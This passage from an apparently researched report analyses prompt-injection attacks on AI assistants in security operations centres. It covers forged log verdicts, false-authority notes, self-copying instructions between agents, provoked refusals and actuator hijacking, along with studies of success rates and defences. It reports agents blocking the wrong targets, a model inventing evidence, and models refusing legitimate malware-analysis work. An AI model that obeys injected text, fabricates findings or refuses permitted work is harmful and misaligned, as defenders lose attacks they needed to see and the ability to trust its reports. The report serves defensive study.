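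Some of the coverage overstated the exposure. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. According to the article, 42% of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but a company using either product is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and has permission to act on them. Tenet itself identified at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

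Tenet reported the attacks to the three services in June. It says that whatever could be fixed was fixed before the talk, but that the platforms acknowledge they cannot fix the underlying problem on their side. This is plausible, because a firewall log is less useful if it leaves out what the attacker sent. IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes a list of possible entry points beyond these services, including intrusion alerts, phishing mailboxes, support tickets and vendors' bulletins.

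### From one agent to another

Some security teams already divide an investigation among several agents. Cloudflare (2026) describes a team of specialised agents that analyse alerts for its managed security service. Its design separates evidence collection from the models' reasoning, and the agents make recommendations to human analysts. In a system with fewer safeguards, a triage agent could read a planted log entry and pass a false conclusion to an agent that carries out responses.

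Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often attacks spread in a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. A coordinator divided the work among agents for retrieval, coding, analysis, compliance and output. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 payloads each. Attacks through tool results succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for messages between agents and 19% for the user's own input. Attempts to disrupt the coordinator, such as making it send work to the wrong agent or preventing it from stopping, succeeded 28% of the time.

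Some attacks passed between agents without an obvious order. In some, one agent's output imitated the formatting of a system message, which worked 34% of the time. In others, an agent wrote a reply so long that it pushed the coordinator's instructions out of the coordinator's context, which worked 28% of the time. Filters at the edge of the system would miss both, because the text travels between internal components.

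These rates probably overstate the risk for current models. Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old models, and reported the highest of the three rates for each attack. They also revised payloads that failed in early rounds. The 31% seems to be the success rate after the attacker has compromised the sending agent. If so, an attack that first had to get in through a tool result would succeed about 13% of the time ($0.43 \times 0.31 \approx 0.13$), assuming that both averages apply to the same chain.

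In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested instructions that told each agent to copy them into its output for the next agent. To steal data, the attack had to compromise an agent that read outside documents, another that opened a data file and a third that wrote code to send the data away. The success rate was about 20% lower when agents saw only part of the message history than when they shared all of it. With partial histories, the attack ended if any one agent failed to pass on the instructions. Attacks without self-copying instructions had difficulty compromising more than two agents.

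Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents met at random and talked. The infection reached all ten agents in about five turns when the text also raised its own importance score in their memories, but died out when it did not. Text that can copy itself may still fail to spread, because the surrounding software determines what each agent remembers and passes on.

In the Sentry attack, Seer restated the attacker's fix as its own analysis, so a filter that looks for text repeated across messages might miss it. A record naming Seer as the sender would be accurate, but it would not help much unless it also showed that the analysis was based on an error report that anyone with a public key could have submitted.

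### Whether these attacks behave like malware

Brodt and colleagues call such attacks "promptware", malware that starts from a prompt and acts through a language model. They divide it into a seven-stage "kill chain", the security term for the sequence of steps in an intrusion. The table applies these stages to the demonstrations by Nakajima and Tenet.

| Stage | Meaning for a language model | Closest example |
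|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | The agent reads a scheduled task or a blocked request |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that it should refuse | The attacker presents a harmful step as part of the investigation |
| Reconnaissance | The model explores what it can reach | The forensic agent lists connected machines |
| Persistence | The instruction survives into later sessions | Tenet says that attackers can alter an agent's configuration or memory |
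| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders | None; the forensic agent starts an ordinary remote-control program |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or machines | Seer passes the fix to a coding agent |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The agent hides evidence, redirects a domain or leaks credentials |

Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 covered four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Applications gained memory and more powerful tools over this period, which may explain the increase. But the researchers selected prominent cases, many of them demonstrations, and three cases from 2023 are a small baseline.

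An attack can also reach four stages without being very elaborate. Every successful attack has initial access and an objective. Overriding the model's instructions is enough to count as privilege escalation, and placing the text in an email or message that the assistant may retrieve again counts as persistence. The analysis classifies a 2024 attack on Slack's AI assistant as four stages on this basis.

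The comparison with malware is strongest for persistence and spread. The poisoned memories in the previous section outlasted the session that created them, and Lee and Tiwari's instructions copied themselves from agent to agent. The comparison is much weaker for remote control. Malware operators often keep a channel open for sending new orders, but attackers did this through prompts alone in only two of the 36 cases. In one, instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it check a public web page for updates. In the other, Microsoft's Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server.

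In several other cases, and in Nakajima's privilege-escalation demonstration, the attacker used the model only to start a conventional program, which then provided remote control. Once running, that program is ordinary malware, and the defender can look for it with ordinary security tools.

The two also differ in reliability, since Brodt and colleagues list prompt injection's outcome as non-deterministic and the classical attacks in their comparison as deterministic. A model may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, so every added stage lowers the odds that the whole attack succeeds, as in the calculation that gave 0.36. That may be one reason why none of the 36 cases went beyond five stages, although researchers may also have stopped once they had made their point.

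Brodt and colleagues offer the kill chain as an aid to thinking, not a rigid taxonomy, and accept that attackers can skip or combine stages. It is a useful list of places to look for an attack, but the number of stages in an attack is a poor measure of its severity. In Nakajima's tests, one planted text and one false "no threat" answer could be enough to end an investigation, without the attacker moving between machines or gaining remote control.

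## Missed attacks and false incident summaries

A SOC assistant without tools can still do damage, because people act on what it writes. If it labels the blocked web request from the earlier example as benign, an analyst may close the alert without looking at the attacker's other requests. If its shift report leaves the request out, the next team won't know that someone is probing the server. If it advises doing nothing, the attacker's address stays unblocked.

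These errors are hard to discover afterwards. An analyst who investigates a false alarm learns that it was false, but analysts rarely reopen a closed alert without a reason. They may discover the mistake only when the intruder sets off another sensor.

### The Watchtower experiment

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang measured how often instructions planted in log fields cause such errors. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label log entries, summarise them and recommend responses. For each of these three tasks, they generated 200 entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection, password attacks and scanning. They added an instruction to one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry and left the 80 harmless entries unchanged.

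The instructions used the four wordings described earlier: a direct override, a false claim of authority, forged structure (a fake end to the log data, followed by a verdict) and fake encoding (an override preceded by the name of an encoding scheme).

The researchers tried each wording with no defence and with three defences. "Marked fields" put tags around each field and told the model the contents were untrusted data. "Phrase filter" did the same and also removed text that looked like an injection. "Fixed answers" used the tags and warning but not the filter, and limited the output to a few labels or prewritten sentences.

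An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on advice succeeded if the model recommended no action or discouraged escalation. For summaries, the attacker succeeded if the model followed the injected instruction, left out the attack or gave a benign verdict that contradicted the log.

| Task | Wording | No defence | Marked fields | Phrase filter | Fixed answers |
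|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice | Direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Advice | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
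| Advice | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The table omits fake encoding, which scored 0% in all 12 combinations of task and defence. The text after the encoding scheme's name was plain English, so the model had nothing to decode. These results are therefore closer to a repeat of the direct override test than to evidence about encoded instructions.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest that direct overrides failed to change labels because developers train models to resist that well-known phrase. A SOC that tested its assistant only with such phrases could wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe. The researchers' simulated analyst, based on earlier studies, had predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier. The real figure was zero, so results for one generation of models can be a poor guide to the next.

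### From a log entry to a misleading summary

In one of the study's examples, an attacker tries to insert a database command through a web address. The address field contains the command, followed by a forged end-of-logs marker and a forged final verdict of "benign".

The verdict therefore appears after the apparent end of the evidence, where a SOC's own software might put its conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's summary described the entry as "routine application traffic" that had been classified as benign.

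An accurate summary would have reported the attempted SQL injection and the forged verdict, which is evidence that the attacker expected a language model to read the log. The false summary omits both and suggests that an earlier check had cleared the event, although the verdict came only from the attacker. An analyst who reads this summary has little reason to open the record.

### Why summaries fail more often than labels

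Without a defence, attacks succeeded on 38% of summaries on average, compared with 21% of labels and 21% of recommendations. Pandey and Bhujang attribute the difference to the number of choices a summary involves. To label an entry, the model makes one decision, which a recognisable database command may settle. To summarise the entry, the model must also choose which details to emphasise or omit and how to express doubt, so an injected instruction has more ways to change the result.

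The scoring also contributes to the gap, because a summary that played down an attack could count as a failure, while a label of "suspicious" instead of "malicious" did not. For forged structure, this explains only a small part of the difference. Fewer than 8% of labels in any test were downgraded this way, so counting them would raise the success rate on labels from 17% to at most 25%, compared with 96% on summaries.

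When there was no defence, false authority showed the opposite pattern, succeeding on 68% of labels and 49% of summaries. A note from a supposed administrator is a direct answer to whether an event is benign. The higher average for summaries therefore comes from forged structure and may not hold for every kind of attack.

Failed summaries are also harder to detect automatically. A monitor could easily count alerts that the model labelled benign, but failed summaries often lack that label. In the study, 96% of the undefended summaries with forged structure failed, and none contained an explicit benign label. Across all the summary tests, only about 7% of the attacker's successes had one. The rest left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act.

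The example above doesn't quite fit these figures, because its summary contains the word "benign". The scoring probably counted only formal verdicts. If so, searching for the word would catch more failures than the figures suggest, but it would still miss summaries that left out the attack, and it would flag accurate summaries that described other traffic as benign.

### What the defences changed

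Averaged over all tasks and wordings, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the phrase filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages include fake encoding, which never worked, and direct overrides, which rarely did. An attacker who used the most effective wording for each task would have succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 26% with the phrase filter and 30% with fixed answers. By that measure, the phrase filter did better than fixed answers, although the difference could easily be chance.

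Restricting the model to fixed answers can also make attacks more successful. False authority succeeded on 15% of labels with marked fields alone, and on 33% when the researchers also restricted the output. They suggest that the false claim makes the model more likely to choose "benign" when it has to make a binary choice, but their description of this defence lists three possible labels, including "suspicious". Alternatively, the software may have turned some hedged answers into benign labels.

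The phrase filter had a similar side effect. It raised the success of direct overrides on summaries from 5% to 15%, perhaps because it removed a conspicuous phrase that had made the model less likely to comply. The study did not combine the filter with fixed answers, so it can't show whether the two would work better together.

### How far the results apply

GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by late 2026 standards, and Pandey and Bhujang describe their results as a snapshot of one model. They generated the logs from templates and did not shorten or rewrite them, as a real logging pipeline can. The model also read one entry at a time. In a real shift report, other requests from the same attacker might expose the false verdict, or the missing event might be harder to notice among hundreds of others.

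The researchers estimate a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points for the main rates. That is small enough to establish the fall from 75% to 27% in the table, but too large to rank defences whose results are a few points apart. Even a result of 0 out of 120 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because entries made from the same template are not fully independent.

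Karanjai and colleagues reported a much higher average success rate without defences, 83.4%, but some of the attacks in their benchmark, LogInject, could succeed without hiding anything. Pandey and Bhujang counted only outcomes that concealed or played down an attack, and half of the wordings they tested rarely worked.

The choice of wording alone could explain much of the gap. If the Watchtower average for undefended summaries included only false authority and forged structure, it would be about 73% instead of 38%. The Emerging Evaluations Project, which included failed searches and defined success more narrowly, reported 16.1% in its test of log summaries. None of these averages can serve as a general failure rate for SOC assistants.

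### Errors without an attacker

Models also miss attacks when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 229 questions about 25 security incidents, with tools for examining files, memory and network traffic. GPT-4o-mini, the model in the Watchtower study, failed on 71.2% of the questions, answering 46.3% wrongly and giving up on 24.9%. Giving up is much safer because the analyst then knows that the work isn't finished.

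Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 18.3% of the questions and GPT-5 on 19.3%, but the best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. An early error could cause later ones, for instance when a model failed to extract a malicious file and then couldn't analyse it.

A benchmark from June 2026 is closer to everyday log analysis. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models system logs from 51 scenarios, none designed to deceive a language model. The models had to triage alerts and look for movement to another machine, changes that let an intruder keep access, and theft of data. The table combines results from the researchers' own lab and a public dataset, using logs they converted into a compact format.

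| Model | Attacks caught in triage | Movement to other machines found | Ways of keeping access found | Data thefts found | Harmless log sections flagged in triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10 | 5 of 24 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 7 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 12 of 24 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 5 of 24 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 24 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 9% |
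| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 11 of 24 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 81% |

Four of the five models caught every attack in triage, but the two Gemini models also flagged about 80% of the harmless log sections. A model that flags that many sections will catch most attacks even if it can't tell them apart from harmless activity. The models were much worse at detecting movement between machines. The best model missed half of the cases, and GPT-5 missed 22 of 24.

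Anand and colleagues counted only events that a model rated highly suspicious. Including those rated moderately suspicious mostly added false alarms without finding more attacks. The number of attacks is small, and newer models may do better.

These error rates make it possible to estimate how much harm an injection adds. Let $m$ be the share of attacks that the model misses anyway, and $s$ the chance that an injection hides an attack that the model would otherwise have reported. If the injection doesn't help the model find any attacks, the new share of missed attacks is

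$$m' = m + (1 - m)s.$$

Suppose $s$ is 40%. A model that normally misses 5% of attacks would then miss 43%, while one that normally misses 92%, as GPT-5 did for movement between machines, would miss 95%. Prompt injection therefore adds the most harm when the assistant is otherwise reliable, which is also when analysts have the most reason to trust it.

The Watchtower study has no results for the same logs without injected text, so $m$ is unknown. But the model labelled none of the 120 attacks benign when the injection was a direct override. This suggests that it would have recognised nearly all of them without the injected text, and that the false claims of authority caused most or all of the 68% that it missed. The direct override may also have made the model more suspicious than it would have been with clean logs.

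An intruder who wants to hide a particular event can't normally rely on a model to overlook it by mistake, but can write an injection that targets it.

### Whether analysts notice

The best evidence on how analysts use such output comes from a university SOC, where researchers built an assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 real tickets over about three months. They reused all or part of its text in 91% of their closing reports. On 91 of the tickets, they sent it no messages after the opening request.

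The analysts kept the assistant's verdict in 67% of cases and lowered 8 of its 30 malicious verdicts. In one of these cases, the assistant had mistaken malware mentioned in the alert's reference material for something found on the machine.

However, an attacker trying to hide an intrusion would want a benign verdict. The published counts imply that analysts also closed as benign all 38 tickets that the assistant had called benign. They may have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently re-examined the tickets for the study. The study therefore shows that analysts correct an assistant that is too suspicious, but not whether they would catch an attack it missed.

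If an intrusion looks like familiar, harmless activity, an injection might only need to make the assistant mark it as uncertain for analysts to dismiss it. Of the 40 tickets that the assistant marked as uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. They often had good reason, since 15 of the 26 involved the same alert about a type of connection that students commonly set up.

The assistant also invented a suspicious domain name that appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered the error only by asking where the name had come from. It is encouraging that the analyst caught this error, but an omitted attack would leave the reader with no such detail to question.

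Analysts became much more willing to use the drafts once the software attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The model could not alter these images, so analysts could quickly check many of its claims against them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased people's reliance on AI, but reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. Screenshots make a claim about a known address easy to check, but an analyst may have to read the original logs to find an attack missing from a summary.

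Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC workers. Of five risks, the interviewees rated over-reliance on the model highest, mainly because it could cause them to miss attacks. A few admitted that they did not always check its output. One manager described how people might skip a review because the tool had worked well before, then keep skipping reviews until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing.

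Interviews can't show how often this happens, and people may check less than they say. Banstola and colleagues also chose analysts with at least six months' experience to reduce the chance of missed errors, and told them to treat the assistant's output as advice. A less experienced team under pressure might check less.

Neither study showed analysts a summary that an attacker had corrupted. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. The researchers would vary the model's explanations, sources and stated confidence. If some summaries also omitted a real attack, the experiment would directly measure how many of these failures analysts catch.

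## Alert flooding, false leads and responses turned against the defender

Injected text can also waste a SOC's time or turn its own tools against it. The assistant might raise alarms about harmless events, send analysts after the wrong machine, or fail to finish its analysis. An automated system might block something the business needs. Older attacks that don't involve AI can cause problems similar to each of these.

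| Effect | How injected text causes it | Similar attack without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many false alerts | The assistant escalates harmless events | The attacker sends traffic that sets off many detection rules |
| One false lead | The assistant blames the wrong machine, person or program | The attacker leaves misleading files or tools behind |
| No analysis | An agent keeps calling tools, or the model refuses to read the evidence | A huge or malformed file crashes or slows a scanner |
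| Harmful response | An agent blocks or disconnects something the defender needs | Forged traffic makes an automatic rule block a legitimate address |

### Alert floods before language models

In March 2001, the FBI warned about Stick, a program that automated the flooding of intrusion detection systems. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) explains that the attack works because a detection system must report alerts to an operator through a fixed-capacity channel. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) calls this kind of attack "informational denial of service". In its example, an attacker keeps trying wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The log-in alerts keep the operators too busy to respond to the temperature sensors in time.

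Alerts can also surge without an attacker. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) covers a review of about 16.9 million SOC alerts, of which 0.43% came from employees' use of AI tools. These alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise. Coding agents open command shells and read stored credentials, which can look like the start of an intrusion.

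### What 150 false alerts do to a queue

Suppose four analysts each work eight hours a day and spend ten minutes on each alert. Together they can check 192 alerts a day. If 160 arrive, they can check them all and have time for another 32. If an attacker adds 150 false alerts, 310 arrive, and a genuine alert taken at random has a

$$\frac{192}{310} \approx 62\%$$

chance of same-day review. The first 32 false alerts use up only spare time, but each one after that leaves another alert unchecked. At the end of the day, 118 alerts remain. Even if the flood stops, the team needs almost four more days to clear them.

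Most SOCs rank alerts by severity instead of choosing at random. Suppose 40 of the 160 ordinary alerts are rated high-severity, including the genuine one. The analysts check all the high-severity alerts first, then choose at random among the rest.

| Attacker's influence on severity | Alerts with a high rating | Chance of same-day review for the genuine alert |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the false alerts get low ratings | 40 | 100% |
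| Raises the false alerts to high | 190 | 100% |
| Lowers the genuine alert only | 39 | 56% |
| Raises the false alerts and lowers the genuine one | 189 | 2.5% |

Ranking alerts by severity fully protects the genuine alert from a flood of low-severity ones. It also works against 150 false alerts with high ratings, because analysts can still review all 190 higher-rated alerts in a day, although they then have time for only two of the 120 low-rated alerts. If the attacker can also lower the genuine alert's rating, its chance of review falls to 2.5%, far worse than with no ranking.

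Attackers can make some models rate malware as less severe. *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack that adds a cover story to malware, in text that never runs. By the paper's strict measure, the attack succeeded 85.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which called the malware benign. GPT-5.5 Pro downgraded samples to "suspicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 also lowered its severity ratings significantly.

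In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested the newer Gemini 4 on alerts from a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Without any injected text, Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attacks. Fixed instructions such as "classify as benign" did not make it close any others. Canale then had another model write cover stories for fields an attacker could control, such as a command line or a written justification. The first cover story made Gemini 4 close 17% of the remaining 24 attacks, and three more attempts with feedback did not raise that figure.

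### Making harmless evidence look suspicious

Prompt injection may be better at making harmless evidence look suspicious than at making an attack look harmless. Kim, Kim and Min (2026) tested a GPT-4o system that sorts messages for forensic investigators. They made 9,000 variants of 300 synthetic messages by injecting text into them. The injected text made the system label normal messages suspicious in 54.1% of cases and suspicious messages normal in 8.5%. This may be because a suspicious message contains evidence against a "normal" verdict, while a harmless message rarely contains proof that it is harmless.

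Many SOCs want a model to filter out false alerts. In Canale's simulation, a model reduced them from 32.7 a day to about 3, closing roughly 90%. If a model also closed 90% of an attacker's ordinary decoys, the attacker would have to send 1,500 to put 150 in front of analysts. If the decoys carried injected text that worked 54.1% of the time, about 277 harmless events would be enough. The two rates come from different models and types of evidence, so the fivefold difference is only illustrative.

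A simple defence could remove this advantage. When Kim and colleagues told the model to treat evidence as untrusted data, the overall success rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. The original overall rate is the average of the rates for the two directions, which implies that each was tested equally often. After the change, the rate for false alarms could therefore be at most 1.2%, and the attacker would need at least 12,500 events, far more than an ordinary flood. An attacker who adapted the wording to the defence might need fewer.

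Few studies directly measure flooding through a model. Kim and colleagues tested verdicts on individual messages, not a team's queue. LogInject includes false positives among its four attack goals, but the overall rates that Karanjai and colleagues report combine all four. Canale tested a heavier load by multiplying the simulated company's people and traffic by ten. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, the share of attacks that one set of detectors found fell from 62% to 32%. The extra load was ordinary activity, so the result shows how scarce attention affects detection but doesn't measure how well injection creates the load.

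### One convincing false lead

A single false lead can take as much time as a small flood of alerts. An analyst who spends six hours on the wrong machine could have checked 36 alerts instead, which is more than the whole team's spare capacity in the example.

Intruders can leave false leads without AI, for instance by using another group's tools, but that evidence has to withstand an analyst's checks. Injected text can make an AI assistant report a lead that the evidence contradicts, such as the payroll workstation in LevelBlue's Windows test. An analyst who trusts the assistant's summary may start by searching the wrong machine.

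Misleading names in code can produce a subtler false lead. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make scrambled JavaScript readable. The program was a harmless physics simulation with some variables given misleading names, such as "attraction" for the strength of repulsion. The model kept the wrong names in all 12 runs across four prompts, including one that warned of adversarial names. In 15 of 17 runs, it also wrote comments that correctly described what the code did. An analyst who read only the names in reconstructed malware could misunderstand it.

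Names alone did not make the harmless program look malicious, because the model corrected names that suggested data theft. Asking it to write a fresh version of the program, instead of unscrambling the old one, also reduced the share of runs with wrong names to at most 20%.

### Analysis that never finishes

If an agent's model keeps requesting tool calls and the software sets no limit, the investigation can continue indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "infinite agentic loop". In the paper's main example, from an open-source project called Bisheng, each time the model requests a web search, the software adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model usually stops requesting searches on its own, but the software has no limit that would force it to stop.

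The cost grows faster than the number of steps because the model processes the whole context each time. If every step adds $t$ tokens, then $n$ steps require it to process

$$t + 2t + \dots + nt = \frac{t\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. At 2,000 tokens per step, 10 steps take 110,000 tokens and 100 steps take 10.1 million. Reusing earlier computation lowers the bill, but the context eventually reaches the model's limit.

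Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 repositories of agent software and confirmed 68 such flaws in 47 projects. Those projects make up under 1% of the repositories, though the tool finds only flaws that are visible in the code and may miss some of those. Popular frameworks let developers limit the number of steps, but developers sometimes leave the limits out or apply them to the wrong part of the program. The researchers assume that an attacker could use a document or support ticket to keep an agent running. They found the flaws by analysing code, so their count is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work.

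*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports an attack in which a malicious MCP tool server draws agents into long chains of calls. Across six models, it multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658, while the agent could still complete the user's task. In Canale's simulation, a model call to triage an alert cost at most $0.009. The same multiplier would raise that to as much as about $6 per alert, or roughly $950 a day for 160 alerts. Many companies could afford this for a while, so the delay from the extra calls might matter more than the expense.

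The attack requires control of a tool that the agent uses, such as an outside service for looking up suspicious addresses, so someone who can only write log entries can't carry it out. Simpler ways to exhaust a model need only text in a file. ESET describes a malicious software package whose main file repeated a stock phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before it reached the harmful code. ESET also suggests that attackers could steer agents towards actions that need human approval, then exploit the delay.

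### Provoking a refusal

Attackers have placed requests about weapons in malicious code, as in the Hades campaign and the script that used the GuardBreaker technique, hoping that a model will refuse to analyse the rest. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) explains that the technique targets systems that feed the beginning of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted. Socket, a security company whose researchers studied Hades, gave a similar explanation, according to SC Media, and stressed that conventional detection rules still work. A SOC that runs those rules alongside the model would lose only part of its analysis if the model refused.

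The experiments on refusal are small and give mixed results. *Acoda* (2026) describes adding a dangerous-looking code fragment, with warning comments, inside a loop that never runs. Two older code models each analysed ten altered programs three times, and each refused in some, but fewer than half, of its 30 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 was much less likely to refuse. When Guzmán Lorenzo added inert text, including legal threats and weapons terms, to the physics simulation, the model recognised it as dead code or prompt injection in all seven exploratory tests.

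When readable code contained functions that actually behaved like malware, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused to help in all three runs. Opus also refused in all five runs when Guzmán Lorenzo framed a request about the harmless simulation as security work. These refusal counts may be too high, because the scoring searched for words such as "malware" and "do not run", which a useful malware report might also contain. A manual check of ten runs agreed with the automatic scores.

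Models also refuse legitimate security work when nobody is attacking them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 18.9% of those for incident response, but none for log analysis. How close a request was in meaning to harmful content predicted refusals much better than keywords did. Malware analysis is therefore a more promising target than log summaries for attacks that provoke refusals, and an attacker may not need specific forbidden words.

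Seymour uses the broader term "denial of analysis" for attacks that prevent an agent from reaching any conclusion. If a SOC sends every refused or unfinished case to a person, those cases join the same queue as other alerts. In the capacity example, 33 such cases a day would be enough to overload the team.

### Responses aimed at the defender

Automatic responses can harm the defender even without injection. In Canale's simulation, 2 of the 16 automatic actions each day affected harmless activity that resembled an attack. Automation contained only 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes, while having people review every alert contained 32, in a median of 28.7 minutes. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) warns that one bad recommendation to block an address could take effect on every machine at once.

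*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether agents choose the right targets. Each agent investigated 40 simulated intrusions and could disconnect a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. Meanwhile, the attacker moved from a phishing email towards stealing data. Every scenario contained injected text.

| Model | Intrusions where it took action | Intrusions with a wrong action | Wrong action, when it acted at all | Average step of first action |
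|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint because it took wrong actions in the fewest intrusions. It did so largely by acting less often. Every agent acted on at least one wrong target in 70% or more of the intrusions where it took action. The agents usually acted on the right target too, so a SOC might stop the attacker but also take down a working service.

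The experiment had no control without injected text, so it can't show how many of these errors the attacker caused. Barnes did count actions that used a name or address found only in the injected text. Text written to fit the incident caused such actions in 15–25% of cases, while obvious commands rarely did. Most of the wrong actions therefore probably had other causes, although injected text can mislead an agent without naming the target.

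Xuan Dong Nguyen studied attacks that deliberately cause such actions and called them "actuator hijacking", after the part of a machine that carries out a command. The attacker has no access to the SOC and can only generate activity that a monitored machine logs. A model reads the log and chooses a response, which the system carries out without asking a person. Nguyen divides the attacks into five categories, illustrated here with hypothetical examples.

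| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Detection suppression | The agent switches off the rule that caught the attacker |
| Adversarial enforcement, or self-inflicted denial of service | The agent blocks an address that the company needs |
| Blast-radius leverage | The agent sends a harmful firewall rule to every machine |
| Incident-integrity manipulation | The agent falsifies the record of the incident |
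| Context bleed | Text from one incident affects the response to another |

Nguyen tested eight scenarios from four of these categories on a working detection and response system. Three succeeded when the system had no defences. In one, the system blocked its own network gateway, which connects the network to the outside. Such a block could disrupt the whole organisation and might stop remote staff from undoing it.

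An older automatic blocking rule could also block the gateway if an attacker forged its address as the source of an attack. This is difficult for many kinds of traffic because the attacker doesn't receive the replies. An attacker can easily write the address into a log message, though, and a model may treat it as the source even when the SIEM has recorded the true one in another field.

None of the eight scenarios succeeded against Nguyen's full defence, which restricts privileged actions to values from trusted fields. This is a useful demonstration, but eight scenarios with one model in one deployment can't establish the size of the risk or the improvement. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, the three successes without the defence would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%, and the zero successes with it would be compatible with a rate of up to roughly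 a third. If the defence made no difference, all three successes would still occur in the undefended runs by chance about one time in eight.

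## Leakage of data the assistant can read

A SOC assistant reads a lot of data that an intruder would otherwise spend days collecting, so an attacker may care more about stealing that data than about causing a false verdict.

An intruder can learn from the SOC's detection rules which actions raise an alert, and infer which do not. Open investigations show how much of the intrusion the SOC has noticed, and a network map shows where to go next. Microsoft's guide to an agent that diagnoses faults in its Azure cloud illustrates the range of data an assistant can read, including request traces, custom logs, resource metrics, the connections between resources and a history of configuration changes.

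Credentials are probably the most useful data to an attacker, although nobody intends to log them. People type a password into the username box by mistake, and the log entry for the failed login records it as a username. Developers put access keys in commands, which endpoint sensors record. An analyst may never notice one key among millions of records, but a model with a search tool can look for text that matches the format of a key. If the assistant serves several organisations, it may also be able to read other customers' data.

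### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He listed 17 cases since April 2023 in products including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub's MCP server. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave.

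A SOC assistant normally meets the first two conditions by design. It needs private data from the SIEM, and the security logs it reads are, as Pandey and Bhujang describe them, "records of adversarial interaction". A company can keep a coding assistant away from strangers' web pages, but it can't keep a SOC assistant away from attackers' text without removing most of what the assistant investigates. Whether an outsider can steal data therefore depends mostly on whether the assistant has a way to send it out.

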